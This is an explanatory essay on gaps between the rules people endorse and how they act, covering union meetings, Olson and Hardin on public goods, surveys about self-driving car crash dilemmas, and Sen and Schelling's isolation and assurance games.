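# Collective Action Gaps Between the Rules People Endorse and What They Do

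## The gap between the rule people support and what they do

People often say a rule should bind everyone, themselves included, but act against it as long as it does not exist. This is an endorsed rule. When people act against an endorsed rule because each person's best choice depends on what others do, the difference between the rule and their behavior is a collective action gap. These gaps occur with taxes, fishing limits, pollution controls and trade union dues. People's actions can also differ from what they say because they misjudge what others think, do not mean what they say, or give in to temptation.

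Attendance at union meetings is an everyday example. In a study published in 1955, Hjalmer Rosen and R. A. Hudson Rosen surveyed one district of the International Association of Machinists, an American union. The district no longer fined members for missing meetings, and one member said attendance had dropped "something awful". Only 29 percent of the members were satisfied with attendance, and no other topic in the survey drew as much dissatisfaction. Evidently, many members wanted full meetings but stayed away from them.

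The Rosens thought these members were inconsistent because, if they disliked the poor attendance, they could all go. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey and called the members' actions and attitudes "a model of rationality". Good attendance may strengthen the union, which benefits every member, but each member gets that benefit whether or not he attends, and his own attendance makes no noticeable difference to it.

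The disagreement comes from the word "they", which can mean all the members together, who could fill the hall, or each member alone, who could not. A member deciding whether to attend, given what others do, compares two evenings that differ only by his own attendance. When he considers what rule should bind everyone, he compares a full hall with an empty one, and his answer expresses a coordination preference, a preference about what everyone does together. He can therefore stay at home and vote to fine everyone who stays at home without contradicting himself.

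### Public goods, externalities and equilibrium

Olson defines a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from some members of a group once any member has it. A wage rise that a union wins for a whole factory is a public good for the workers there. Whether a good is public depends on the group, so a parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route but a private one for people who must buy a seat in the stands. *The Possibility of Cooperation* (Taylor 1987) adds the condition that one person's use must leave at least some of the good for others. An open pasture fails this condition, because grass that one cow has eaten is gone, but it raises much the same difficulty, since nobody can keep the other cows out. The gap between rule and conduct arises from this inability to exclude others.

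An externality is an effect of one person's action on other people that the person neither pays for nor gets paid for. Chimney smoke is the standard example of a harmful externality. Contributing to a public good has a beneficial one, because most of the benefit goes to others.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice. If someone takes tea when coffee costs the same, an observer can safely infer that they prefer tea, because other people's choices don't affect what they drink. The inference is much less safe when the result depends on many people. When the machinist stays home for the evening, an observer can infer that he prefers his sofa to a chair in a half-empty hall, but not whether he prefers a half-empty hall to a full one.

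An equilibrium is a pattern of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. A pattern can be an equilibrium even if everyone dislikes it. This happens in the simplest kind of social dilemma, where each person does better by not cooperating, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does.

### Why acting alone may not pay

Suppose that 100,000 households in a town heat with wood and the smoke spoils every winter. Clean air would be worth 1,000 to each household, and giving up the stove would cost each one 200. If a single household gives up its stove, the air improves by an amount worth 0.01 to each household in town. (The sum assumes that every stove smokes equally and that the effects simply add up: 100,000 times 0.01 is 1,000.)

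A ban on stoves is then worth 1,000 minus 200, or 800, to each household. Giving up the stove alone brings in 0.01 and costs 200, a loss of 199.99. The four possible results for one household are these:

| | No other household gives up its stove | All other households give up theirs |
|---|---|---|
| This household gives up its stove | −199.99 | 800 |
| This household keeps its stove | 0 | 999.99 |

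In either column, the household is better off by 199.99 if it keeps its stove. If every household keeps its stove for this reason, they all end at 0, though all would rather have 800. The payoffs are the same for a household that strongly wants the ban as for one that has never thought about it.

Taylor takes the general form from the political scientist Russell Hardin. Every unit of cost that someone contributes produces a total benefit *r*, which *N* people share equally. The contributor gets back *r*/*N* for a cost of 1, so contributing leaves that person better off only if *r* is larger than *N*, however many others contribute. If everyone contributes, each person gains *r* − 1, which is better than no one contributing whenever *r* is above 1. The dilemma therefore arises whenever *r* lies between 1 and *N*. In the town, *r* is 5, since a cost of 200 yields a total of 1,000, and *N* is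 100,000. If only four households shared that 1,000, each would get 250, and putting out the stove would be worthwhile even for a household acting alone. A larger group weakens the reason to contribute here because the households divide a fixed total. Taylor points out that it need not do so where one person's share does not shrink as others join.

Setting an example could change the calculation, because a contributor also benefits from whatever others add in response. But one household would have to lead about 20,000 others to contribute to break even. Olson argued that nobody in a large organization feels the loss of one dues payer, so no member can expect to drive others out by leaving. By the same reasoning, nobody can expect to bring others in by joining.

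Olson held that even a wholly unselfish farmer would not cut his output to raise prices for other farmers, because none of them would notice the difference. In the town example, though, one household's restraint brings 0.01 to each of 100,000 households, a total of 1,000, which is five times the 200 it costs. A household that gave its neighbors' gains about a fifth of the weight it gives its own would put out the stove even without a ban. Olson's claim depends on counting an unnoticeable benefit as no benefit, and Taylor objects that a small benefit is never infinitesimal. Olson has a partial reply, that an altruist with 200 to spare may do more good with it elsewhere. Even so, households in this example keep their stoves burning because they care much less about strangers than about themselves, which does not make their support for the ban insincere.

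### Olson, Hardin and agreed coercion

The modern discussion starts in the 1960s with Olson and the biologist Garrett Hardin, but the idea is much older. On Taylor's reading, Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that everyone prefers peace to a war of all against all but nobody has a reason to hold back alone, so people have reason to set up a government strong enough to make everyone keep the peace.

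Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act to achieve their shared interests, even if they agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. This contradicted the common view that groups tend to pursue their shared interests. His argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied exceptions to it. Olson thought large groups act because of coercion or selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Unions, for example, offered insurance only to members or made membership a condition of the job. States collect taxes, and he observed that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even when it could appeal to patriotism.

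His best evidence comes from votes. The sponsors of the Taft-Hartley Act, an American labor law, apparently expected workers to reject compulsory union membership if they could choose freely. The act therefore let a union require all employees to join only if a majority of everyone eligible voted for it in a secret ballot. In the first four months unions won all but 4 of 664 such ballots, and more than 90 percent of the employees voted for compulsion. After four years the unions had won 97 percent of the ballots, and in 1951 Congress dropped the ballot requirement. Yet in the union branches that Leonard Sayles and George Strauss studied in the same period, attendance at meetings was often below 5 percent of members.

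The ballots are slightly weaker evidence than they look, because unions presumably petitioned where they expected to win, and a worker who already paid dues gave up little by voting that his colleagues should pay too. But he did give up his freedom to stop paying, and the vote was secret and had consequences, so it is hard to dismiss the result as talk. The evidence is weaker for Olson's stronger claim that large unions could not last without compulsion, since parts of Britain had high union membership even though few workplaces required it.

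Union dues and attendance require people to give something, while other cases require them to hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls these "resource contribution" and "constraint" cases. The best-known constraint case is the hypothetical pasture in Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Each herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds and bears only a fraction of the overgrazing. If an extra cow earns its owner 1 and causes lost grazing worth 3, shared equally among ten herdsmen including the owner, the owner gains 0.7 and the village as a whole loses 2. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so the herds grow until the pasture fails.

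Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", such as parking meters and taxes. People grumble about compulsory taxes but accept them because they can see that voluntary taxes would favor those without a conscience. Hardin's phrase accurately describes an endorsed rule, and under such a rule a person who evades what he can but votes for enforcement need not be confused.

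Neither Hardin nor Olson settled how much coercion people need. Hardin describes a pasture open to everyone, but Taylor doubts that historical grazing commons were usually open. Wikipedia's article *Tragedy of the commons* cites Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons*, which describes local communities that looked after shared resources without regulation from above. Taylor also faults Olson for treating the decision to contribute as a one-time choice. People who meet repeatedly can cooperate on the condition that others do, and some groups then close the gap themselves.

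### Four readings of a gap

The machinist who wants full meetings and stays at home fits at least four explanations, and each predicts something that the others do not.

Someone who supports a fine for missing meetings but misses them himself may face a collective action problem, in which he would accept the burden of attending under a rule that applied to everyone but not on his own. Evidence for this would be that he votes for the fine in a ballot that counts, knowing that it will apply to him, and keeps missing meetings until it takes effect. Without the fine, he might skip meetings even if everyone else attended, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or he might attend gladly once he was confident that others would, as in an assurance game.

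A member may stay away because he is wrong about the others. Perhaps most members would like to go, but each believes the rest would think him a fool for it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. If this is the explanation, he will measurably misjudge how many others would like to go, and he will change his behavior when told the true figure, without any fine or new rule. The change in behavior is not enough evidence by itself, because the same news might also reassure someone in an assurance game.

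His endorsement may be insincere, since he loses nothing by complaining to an interviewer about attendance. If so, his support for the fine should vanish once his answer can make him pay it. But some loss of support doesn't prove insincerity. A household in the smoky town that sincerely values clean air at 1,000 should still reject a ban that costs it 1,200. A fair test therefore sets the cost well below the benefit the person claims.

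Alternatively, he may mean what he says but lack the willpower to leave the house. In that case his problem has little to do with the other members, and he would welcome a constraint on himself alone, such as a colleague who collects him at seven or a deposit that he forfeits if he stays in. The household in the smoky town, by contrast, would not want a ban on its stove alone, which would cost it 199.99. Taylor describes a related case that involves no weakness of will. The sole owner of a fishery may fish it to extinction because he cares little about later years. If he discounts the future by 10 percent a year, a catch worth 100 today counts for 90 if he takes it next year and 81 the year after. With a steep enough discount and slow-breeding fish, he does best by taking everything now. An exhausted resource therefore does not prove that there was a collective action problem. One has to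 ask whether the conduct would continue if the other people were gone.

Which explanation is right matters for any AI system that learns what people want from what they do. A system that watched 100,000 households in the town buy firewood could easily conclude that the town likes its winters as they are, but each purchase reflects only what a household chooses while the others keep burning wood. If the system instead took all professed support at face value, it would count insincere support along with sincere support. The explanations also call for different remedies. A collective action problem needs a rule or some assurance about what others will do, a mistaken belief about others needs accurate information, weak self-control needs a personal commitment, and insincere support may need nothing.

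The best place to start when judging a real gap is exactly what people endorse, since a slight change of wording can create or remove the gap, as surveys about self-driving cars illustrate. The next things to check are the structure of the situation, how far people's cooperation depends on that of others, and whether they misjudge each other's views. Testing sincerity is worthwhile only after that. Researchers can do this by requiring people to give something up for their answer, by comparing votes with purchases, or by measuring how much money the collective outcome is worth to people, as one experiment with social media users did. If a gap remains after these checks, the practical questions are which rule people would keep and what evidence an AI system would need to detect the gap at all. The same checks apply to AI developers who call for a slowdown while they continue to build.

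## Finding out exactly what people endorse: the case of self-driving cars

When a survey reports that people "support" something, the question may have been whether the act is right, whether other people should do it, whether the respondent would do it, or whether a law should require everyone to do it. A household in the smoky town could think it right to give up its stove, hope the neighbors give up theirs, keep its own, and vote for a ban. Another household could do all of this except vote for the ban. Only the first household endorses a rule, so only the first can have a collective action gap. An interviewer can't tell the two households apart without asking about the ban.

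Surveys about self-driving cars show how easily this happens. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked Americans to imagine a car that cannot stop in time and must either hit the pedestrians ahead or swerve and kill its own passenger. They compared a car they call utilitarian, which is programmed to always minimize the number of deaths even if its passenger dies, with one programmed to always protect its passenger. Between June and November 2015 they ran six online studies with a total of 1,928 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid 25 cents each. Such participants do not necessarily represent the American population.

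### Approving of a car and wanting to own it

In Study 1, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also used a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize deaths) to rate the most moral way to program cars and the way they expected manufacturers to program them. The median answers were 85 and 70, respectively, so participants expected cars to be somewhat less utilitarian than they thought cars should be.

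Study 2 (451 participants) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved until it matched the level in Study 1. A question that leaves out the number of pedestrians could therefore get a majority for or against the sacrifice.

In Study 3 (259 participants), people imagined riding alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. Even with a relative in the car, participants on average rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. They then rated their likelihood of buying each car on a scale up to 100, and the median was 50 for a car that would protect them and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative.

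In Study 4, 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each one was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three. Participants were therefore willing to buy a car that kills one person to save ten, as long as they were not the person killed. This difference is one of degree, though, since the self-sacrificing algorithm still received a third of the points for their own car.

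Bonnefon and colleagues call this pattern "the classic signature of a social dilemma". But even a purely self-interested person would want other people's cars to spare pedestrians, since everyone is sometimes a pedestrian. To establish a social dilemma, the researchers would also have had to ask whether people would rather have every car minimize deaths or every car protect its passengers. The paper reports no such question, but it does report whether participants wanted a law.

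### Rejecting the law

In Study 5, 376 participants considered scenarios in which a human driver or an algorithm could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. The median rating for the morality of the sacrifice was 70, about the same for humans and algorithms. Participants were more willing for the law to enforce the sacrifice when an algorithm was driving than when a human was, but average agreement was below the midpoint of the 100-point scale in every scenario. It was highest when an algorithm could save ten people, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true average) of 33 to 46.

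Study 6 asked 393 participants whether the government had a duty to regulate self-driving cars to minimize deaths. Even in the most favorable version, where participants imagined only themselves dying to save ten pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for agreement was 36 to 48 on a 100-point scale. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

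These intervals describe average ratings, not shares of people, so a sizable minority may have wanted the law. Still, the typical participant approved of an act and wanted others to perform it, but did not support a rule that would bind everyone. In the Taft-Hartley ballots, by contrast, workers voted to compel themselves.

Accounts of the research often leave this out. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars*, for example, describes the moral approval and the reluctance to buy, then goes straight to the social dilemma. A reader would assume that the participants wanted a law to resolve it.

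It is consistent to approve of a sacrifice and oppose a law that compels it. Study 1 asked which act was *more moral*, and people can admire someone who dies for strangers without thinking that anyone is obliged to. Participants may also have distrusted the government with such a decision. Or they may have thought the law was a bad deal because it would apply only to self-driving cars, so anyone who disliked it could drive an ordinary one. The surveys can't distinguish between these reasons.

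### Would a law cost lives?

Bonnefon and colleagues feared that a law requiring utilitarian cars could kill more people than it saved. They cite an estimate from a 2014 *McKinsey Quarterly* article that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90 percent of traffic accidents. If the law puts buyers off, people will keep driving ordinary cars for longer, and the deaths in those cars may outnumber the lives the utilitarian software saves.

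A law requiring utilitarian software could do net harm even if it deterred few drivers from switching to self-driving cars. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year, a complete switch to self-driving cars would prevent 9,000 of them, and utilitarian software would prevent 1 percent of the remaining 1,000, or 10 deaths. If the law kept 1 percent of drivers in ordinary cars, it would lead to about 90 deaths a year while preventing 10. It would do net harm if it deterred more than about one driver in 900. If the cars were much less safe and prevented only 2,000 deaths, the software would prevent 80 of the remaining 8,000, and the law would do net harm only if it deterred more than 4 percent of drivers.

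The argument holds numerically as long as dilemmas are rare and the law deters people. The drop from 59 to 21 is weak evidence that it would. Participants had just imagined the car killing them, in one version along with their child, and the same people answered both purchase questions, which encouraged them to contrast the two. The purchases were also hypothetical. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* (Gill, 2021) cites earlier research in which people who said they would adopt a new product got "cold feet" as the time approached. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that their result reflects opinion at the very start of a public issue and may not last.

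A law could also change what people think. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, Bert Huang (2019) described a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save more people. He randomly told some participants that the law required cars to minimize casualties, others that it required cars to put their passengers first, and others that it did not address the question. More people judged the sacrifice morally required when told that the law required minimizing casualties, and more judged it prohibited when told that the law protected passengers. Huang suggests that a law could therefore build approval for itself. His experiment casts doubt on the assumption that attitudes are fixed, but it measured moral judgments rather than purchases, so it does not show that people would become willing to buy such cars.

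Leaving the choice to manufacturers has drawbacks too. Huang recounts that in 2016, news stories reported that a Mercedes-Benz representative had said the company's cars would put their passengers ahead of pedestrians. The bad publicity led its parent company, Daimler, to issue a denial. A fair estimate of the sales lost to a law has to compare sales under that law with sales of cars whose makers either say they put passengers first or won't say what their cars do.

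The argument also depends on people adopting the technology by buying a car. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in some cities, and the company chooses the software for the whole fleet. Ridership can show whether not knowing the crash rule is enough to keep people out of the cars, but not which rule they endorse, because passengers aren't offered a choice of rules.

### Are the dilemmas too unrealistic to matter?

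The argument about delay assumes that dilemmas are rare, and if they are, one might wonder why researchers should ask about them. Gill summarizes the criticism. De Freitas and colleagues argue that a car will hardly ever face such a choice, could not easily detect it, and could not reliably carry out a decision if it did. Nyholm and Smids object that the surveys treat outcomes as certain, whereas a real car has to act on probabilities. In a paper announced by NC State (2025), researchers make the related objection that studies have concentrated on life-and-death cases and neglected everyday, low-stakes driving decisions.

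Bonnefon and colleagues replied in later work that the dilemma is an extreme case of the way cars constantly shift risk between people. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves a little closer to the traffic on its other side, and so shifts a little risk from the cyclist to its passenger. This reply defends studying the dilemma but weakens the 2015 answers as evidence, because they concerned certain death. Someone who refuses a car that would definitely kill them may well accept one that adds a one-in-a-million risk. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments that asked participants to program their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice depended in important ways on how likely they thought injury was.

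Even if the dilemmas are unrealistic, they seem to worry people. Gill asked 1,006 Americans and 672 students to rate the obstacles facing self-driving cars, and both groups rated the choice between passenger and pedestrian as more important than any of the technical, legal or other ethical problems, whether or not they had come across the dilemmas before. These are also questionnaire ratings, and people who rank this worry first may still be willing to ride in a self-driving car.

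### Later surveys with different questions

Other researchers have also found a gap between approving and buying, though its size varies. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people in China about a car with one passenger and five pedestrians in its way. 55.65 percent said they would build a utilitarian car if they were designers, but only 44.13 percent would buy one, a gap of about 11.5 points. 39.13 percent would build an "egoistic" car, which always protects its owner, and 41.52 percent would buy one, so it was no more popular with buyers than the utilitarian car.

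The most popular car in Sui's survey was a "hybrid" that 83.91 percent of respondents would design and 77.39 percent would buy. It protects its owner when the choice is between the owner and pedestrians, and it saves the larger number when only pedestrians are at risk. If a crash would kill either its owner or five pedestrians, it does the same thing as the egoistic car, yet the share of respondents who would buy it was 36 percentage points higher. Some of that difference may come from the order of the questions, since Sui always presented the hybrid last. The rest is presumably because the hybrid's description adds a reassuring clause about other situations. Sui did not ask whether the law should require any of these cars.

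People's viewpoint affects their answers less than one might expect. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Frank and colleagues asked people to judge such cases as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those who took the passenger's place were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than those who took the pedestrian's, but most of them still favored sacrificing the passenger. This is hard to reconcile with Study 2, in which only 23 percent approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian. The discrepancy is a good reason not to rely on any single percentage.

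A survey can also exaggerate approval by offering only two options. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tested this with money that students had earned in a tedious task, about 8.70 euros each on average. One student could cancel one person's earnings, cancel two people's, or let a computer choose between these outcomes at random. When the choice was hypothetical, 55.8 percent of 52 deciders canceled one person's earnings and 34.6 percent chose the random draw. When real money was at stake, 48 percent of 50 deciders canceled one person's earnings and 46 percent chose the draw. With groups this small, the shift could easily be chance. But in both groups more than a third left the choice to the computer, even though canceling one person's earnings obviously meant fewer losses. A two-option survey would have counted many of them as supporters of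 sacrificing one person to spare two.

### Asking from behind a veil of ignorance

People might reject the law partly because the surveys put them in the passenger's seat. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a simpler version, in which a person assumes an equal chance of being anyone affected.

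Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) turned this into a survey method in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. Participants imagined a crash involving one passenger and nine pedestrians, with an equal chance of being any of the ten. A car that minimizes deaths would give them a 10 percent chance of dying, and a car that protects its passenger would give them a 90 percent chance, so even a selfish person should choose the first. People who had gone through this reasoning made more utilitarian choices when they were later asked the policy question about self-driving cars. The researchers ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants and found the same effect in a medical dilemma and in a real decision about which charity to give to. They also checked that the effect did not come merely from thinking about probabilities or taking someone else's perspective.

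Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) object in *Moral Decision Making* that these odds appeal to self-interest, because the participant is nearly always one of the people the rule saves. They prefer to give participants an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) report in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* that this version also increased utilitarian answers and brought participants' willingness to buy closer to their moral judgments.

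The one-in-ten version is better for finding out which rule serves people who don't know who they will be in the crash. Someone who could be any of the ten people involved has a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, and Harsanyi meant self-interest to drive the choice. Even odds are better for finding out whether people care about strangers. A selfish person then faces a 50 percent chance of dying under either rule, so choosing the utilitarian one shows concern for the number of deaths.

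In real life people know roughly how likely they are to be in the car or on foot. Someone who drives everywhere has less to gain from a utilitarian rule than someone who walks to work. Bruno and colleagues told Italian participants about their position step by step, and utilitarian choices became less common once people knew they were personally involved. The order of the information also affected their choices.

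Answers can still change a lot while the veil is in place. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people which patients should get scarce ventilators if they did not know whether they themselves were young or old (*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*). Older participants, who had opposed favoring the young, reversed their position. A veil question helps separate principled objections to a rule from objections based on a person's own situation. It doesn't show that people would vote for the rule when they know their situation, so it can't replace a direct question about the law.

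### Questions that keep the answers apart

A survey about self-driving cars could avoid most of this confusion by using the same crash and the same numbers in every question. It should say what the law currently requires, since Huang's experiment suggests that people's moral judgments depend on it, and it should allow "neither" as an answer. The questions would then be:

1. Is it right for a car to kill its one passenger to save ten pedestrians? If so, is it a duty, or only admirable?
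2. Would you want other people's cars to do this?
3. If other people's cars stayed as they are, would you choose a car that does this?
4. Should a law require every car, including yours, to do this?
5. Would you rather live where every car, including yours, does this, or where every car protects its passengers?

Someone who answers yes to the first, second and fourth questions and no to the third endorses the rule and may have a collective action gap. Someone who rejects the law but would prefer that every car minimize deaths has a coordination preference and objects only to legal compulsion, so a voluntary standard among manufacturers might satisfy them. Someone who wants only other people's cars to sacrifice their passengers does not endorse a rule.

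## Working out which game people are in

Someone who endorses a rule but breaks it might comply without any pressure if everyone else did, or might keep breaking it and enjoy being the exception. Only the second kind of person needs a law with penalties, but both behave the same way until others comply.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with Teddy Green, a Boston Bruins player who suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. *Newsweek* then ran an article on why professionals did not wear helmets. One player said that it was foolish not to wear one, that he went without "because the other guys don't", and that "nobody would mind" if the league required helmets.

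Players had different reasons for not wearing helmets. Some believed that a helmet put them at a disadvantage, so they would gain an edge by leaving theirs off even if everyone else wore one. Others feared ridicule, which would stop once every player had a helmet on. Either kind of player could have said what this one did. Good intentions weren't always enough, either. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said, but Schelling adds that television viewers knew he still went without one.

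### Isolation and assurance

The economist Amartya Sen named the two situations in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). Economists were then debating whether a government should save more for future generations than its citizens save by themselves, and so how heavily it should discount later benefits. Sen argued that citizens who care about the future may save less than they want to, because a person can refuse to save more alone and still sign a contract that makes everyone save more.

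Suppose one unit saved today gives people in the future three units. A citizen counts a unit of his own consumption as 1, a unit for a living stranger as 0.05 and a unit for someone in the future as 0.2. If he saves one unit alone, he loses 1 and values the result at 0.6, so he doesn't save. If a rule makes him and 999 strangers each save one unit, he counts his own loss as 1, the strangers' losses as about 50 and the benefit to people in the future as 600. He will therefore vote for the rule but won't save until it passes.

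This citizen cares about the future, and more than he cares about his contemporaries, so he isn't simply selfish. If he counted a living stranger's unit as 0.6 or more, he would have no reason to support the rule, because the strangers' losses would weigh at least as much as the future's gains. Adam Karbowski points out in a survey of the debate that a choice about later generations mixes concern for later times with concern for other people. Whether saving has this structure therefore depends on how people weigh both. Economists have also disputed whether the structure, if it exists, should change the discount rate.

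Runciman and Sen (1965) had already applied the idea outside saving two years earlier. Their *Games, Justice and the General Will* used the prisoner's dilemma to interpret Rousseau's distinction between what each citizen wants separately and what all of them want as a body.

Both situations can involve any number of people. Let C(*k*) be what a person gets by cooperating when *k* of the other *N* − 1 people cooperate, and D(*k*) what the same person gets by not cooperating. The economist Peter Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, states Sen's two games in a way that comes to this:

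- In the isolation paradox, D(*k*) is larger than C(*k*) for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1, yet C(*N* − 1) is larger than D(0).
- In the assurance problem, the same holds with one exception. When all the others cooperate, C(*N* − 1) is larger than D(*N* − 1).

The smoky town is an isolation paradox, because keeping the stove pays at every *k* from 0 to 99,999.

Sen's assurance problem is very demanding in a large group, because a single defector makes cooperation a mistake. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) illustrates it with Rousseau's story of hunters who surround a stag. The stag escapes through the gap if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit. If 100 other hunters decide independently and each is 99 percent likely to stay, the chance that all of them stay is only about 37 percent. In most real cases, cooperating is the better choice once enough others do, even if some do not. The term "assurance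 game" usually covers these cases too.

### The two-person case

With two people, the games differ in only two payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma below, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, 4 for defecting alone, 2 if both defect and 1 for cooperating alone. Swapping the 3 and the 4 turns it into an assurance game.

| Payoff to one player | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
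| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game: cooperate | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: defect | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average, and defecting earns 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Defecting earns exactly 1 more whatever *p* is, so a player earns more by defecting however much they trust the other to cooperate.

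If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating in the assurance game is worth 1 + 3*p* and defecting is worth 2 + *p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is greater than one half. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If cooperating alone were worth −6 instead of 1, a player would have to be almost 90 percent sure that the other would cooperate for cooperating to be the better choice.

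If both players think the other will probably defect, they defect in either game and get 2 each. An observer who can infer their payoffs only from what they do cannot tell which game they are playing, even after watching for years. Asking whether they would like a rule requiring cooperation doesn't help, because players in either game would rather both cooperate than both defect.

The five survey questions about self-driving cars have the same weakness. To find out which game someone is in, a researcher would have to add a sixth, asking whether they would choose a car that minimized deaths if every other car already did. The answer would still be hypothetical, but experimenters have asked people similar questions with real money at stake and measured how many are conditional cooperators.

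### Enforcement or confidence

Schelling makes the same practical distinction. Some better outcomes last without enforcement once people confidently expect them, while others need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making everyone's choice conditional on everyone else's. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a certain fine of more than 1 for defecting would be enough to secure cooperation. Reassurance would not help, since a player who is sure that the other will cooperate can get 4 by defecting. In the assurance game, a believable announcement could be enough, because neither player has a reason to stop cooperating once both are doing so.

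A government that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma wastes money on inspectors. If it mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game, a campaign to convince people that others will cooperate may get some of them to cooperate for a while, but each of them still does better by stopping.

But confidence can be hard to create without penalties. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls takes up Sen's distinction and argues that even people with a sense of justice, who willingly do their share, do so on the understanding that others will do theirs, which they can't check in a large society. Rawls therefore thinks a just state needs penalties, largely so that the willing can trust one another, though it might seldom have to use them. He also expects people who grow up under just institutions to come to want to do their part when others do. If he is right, good institutions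 would gradually turn prisoner's dilemmas into assurance games.

Enforcement has its own assurance problem. *Assuring Cooperation* points out that an authority is worth obeying only if enough other people obey it. Suppose the smoky town bans stoves, sets a fine of 1,000 and hires inspectors who can visit 10,000 of the houses with smoking chimneys each winter. If all 100,000 households ignore the ban, each has a 10 percent chance of a fine, an expected cost of 100, which is less than the roughly 200 it saves by keeping the stove. If only 40,000 ignore it, the chance rises to 25 percent and the expected cost to 250, so they would do better to comply. The same law and inspectors can therefore fail completely or work almost perfectly, depending on whether people expect about half the town to comply.

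### Schelling's diagrams for many people

Schelling graphs such cases with two curves, one for the payoff to a person who cooperates and one for the payoff to a person who doesn't. The horizontal axis is the number of other people who cooperate. The relative positions of the curves determine which game people are in.

In a many-person prisoner's dilemma, both curves rise to the right, because everyone benefits from other people's cooperation, and the curve for not cooperating is higher throughout. The cooperators' curve ends higher on the right than the other curve starts on the left, so everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if none did. Schelling also looks for the smallest group that gains by cooperating while everyone else carries on as before. In the town, that group is just over 20,000 households. If 30,000 gave up their stoves, each of them would be 100 better off, and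 each of the other 70,000 would be 300 better off. A rule that leaves out most of the town can therefore benefit the households it binds, provided they can hold each other to it, since each would still gain 199.99 by leaving.

In an assurance game the curves cross. Suppose the town can lay pipes for shared heating, and its price falls by 0.003 for each other household that joins. Giving up the stove then costs the first household 200, as before, but saves the last household about 100.

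| Other households that have given up their stoves | Keep the stove | Give it up, ordinary heating | Give it up, shared heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −199.99 | −199.99 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 200.01 | 320.01 |
| 80,000 | 800 | 600.01 | 840.01 |
| 99,999 | 999.99 | 800 | 1,100 |

With ordinary heating, a household always does better by keeping its stove. With shared heating, the curves cross when about 66,700 others have joined. Below that number, households drift back to their stoves, and above it, the remaining households want to join. The town could stay at either end indefinitely. It needs a push past the crossing point to reach the better end, but no permanent enforcement.

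Schelling uses such crossings to argue that the prisoner's dilemma isn't a special kind of problem. If payoffs depend on the number of people who cooperate rather than the proportion, an assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the population shrinks. In a town of 50,000, shared heating would never get cheap enough for a household to want to join, though all would gain 450 if everyone did. In a town of 10,000, everyone would be 70 worse off even if all joined, so there would be no dilemma and nobody should want the ban.

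The curves can also cross twice. In Schelling's example of a committee meeting, going is worthwhile if your presence might make the difference to a quorum, but not if too few others will come or if the room will be full without you. The machinists' union meetings may have worked like this. If so, assurance could have produced a quorum, but full attendance would have required a fine.

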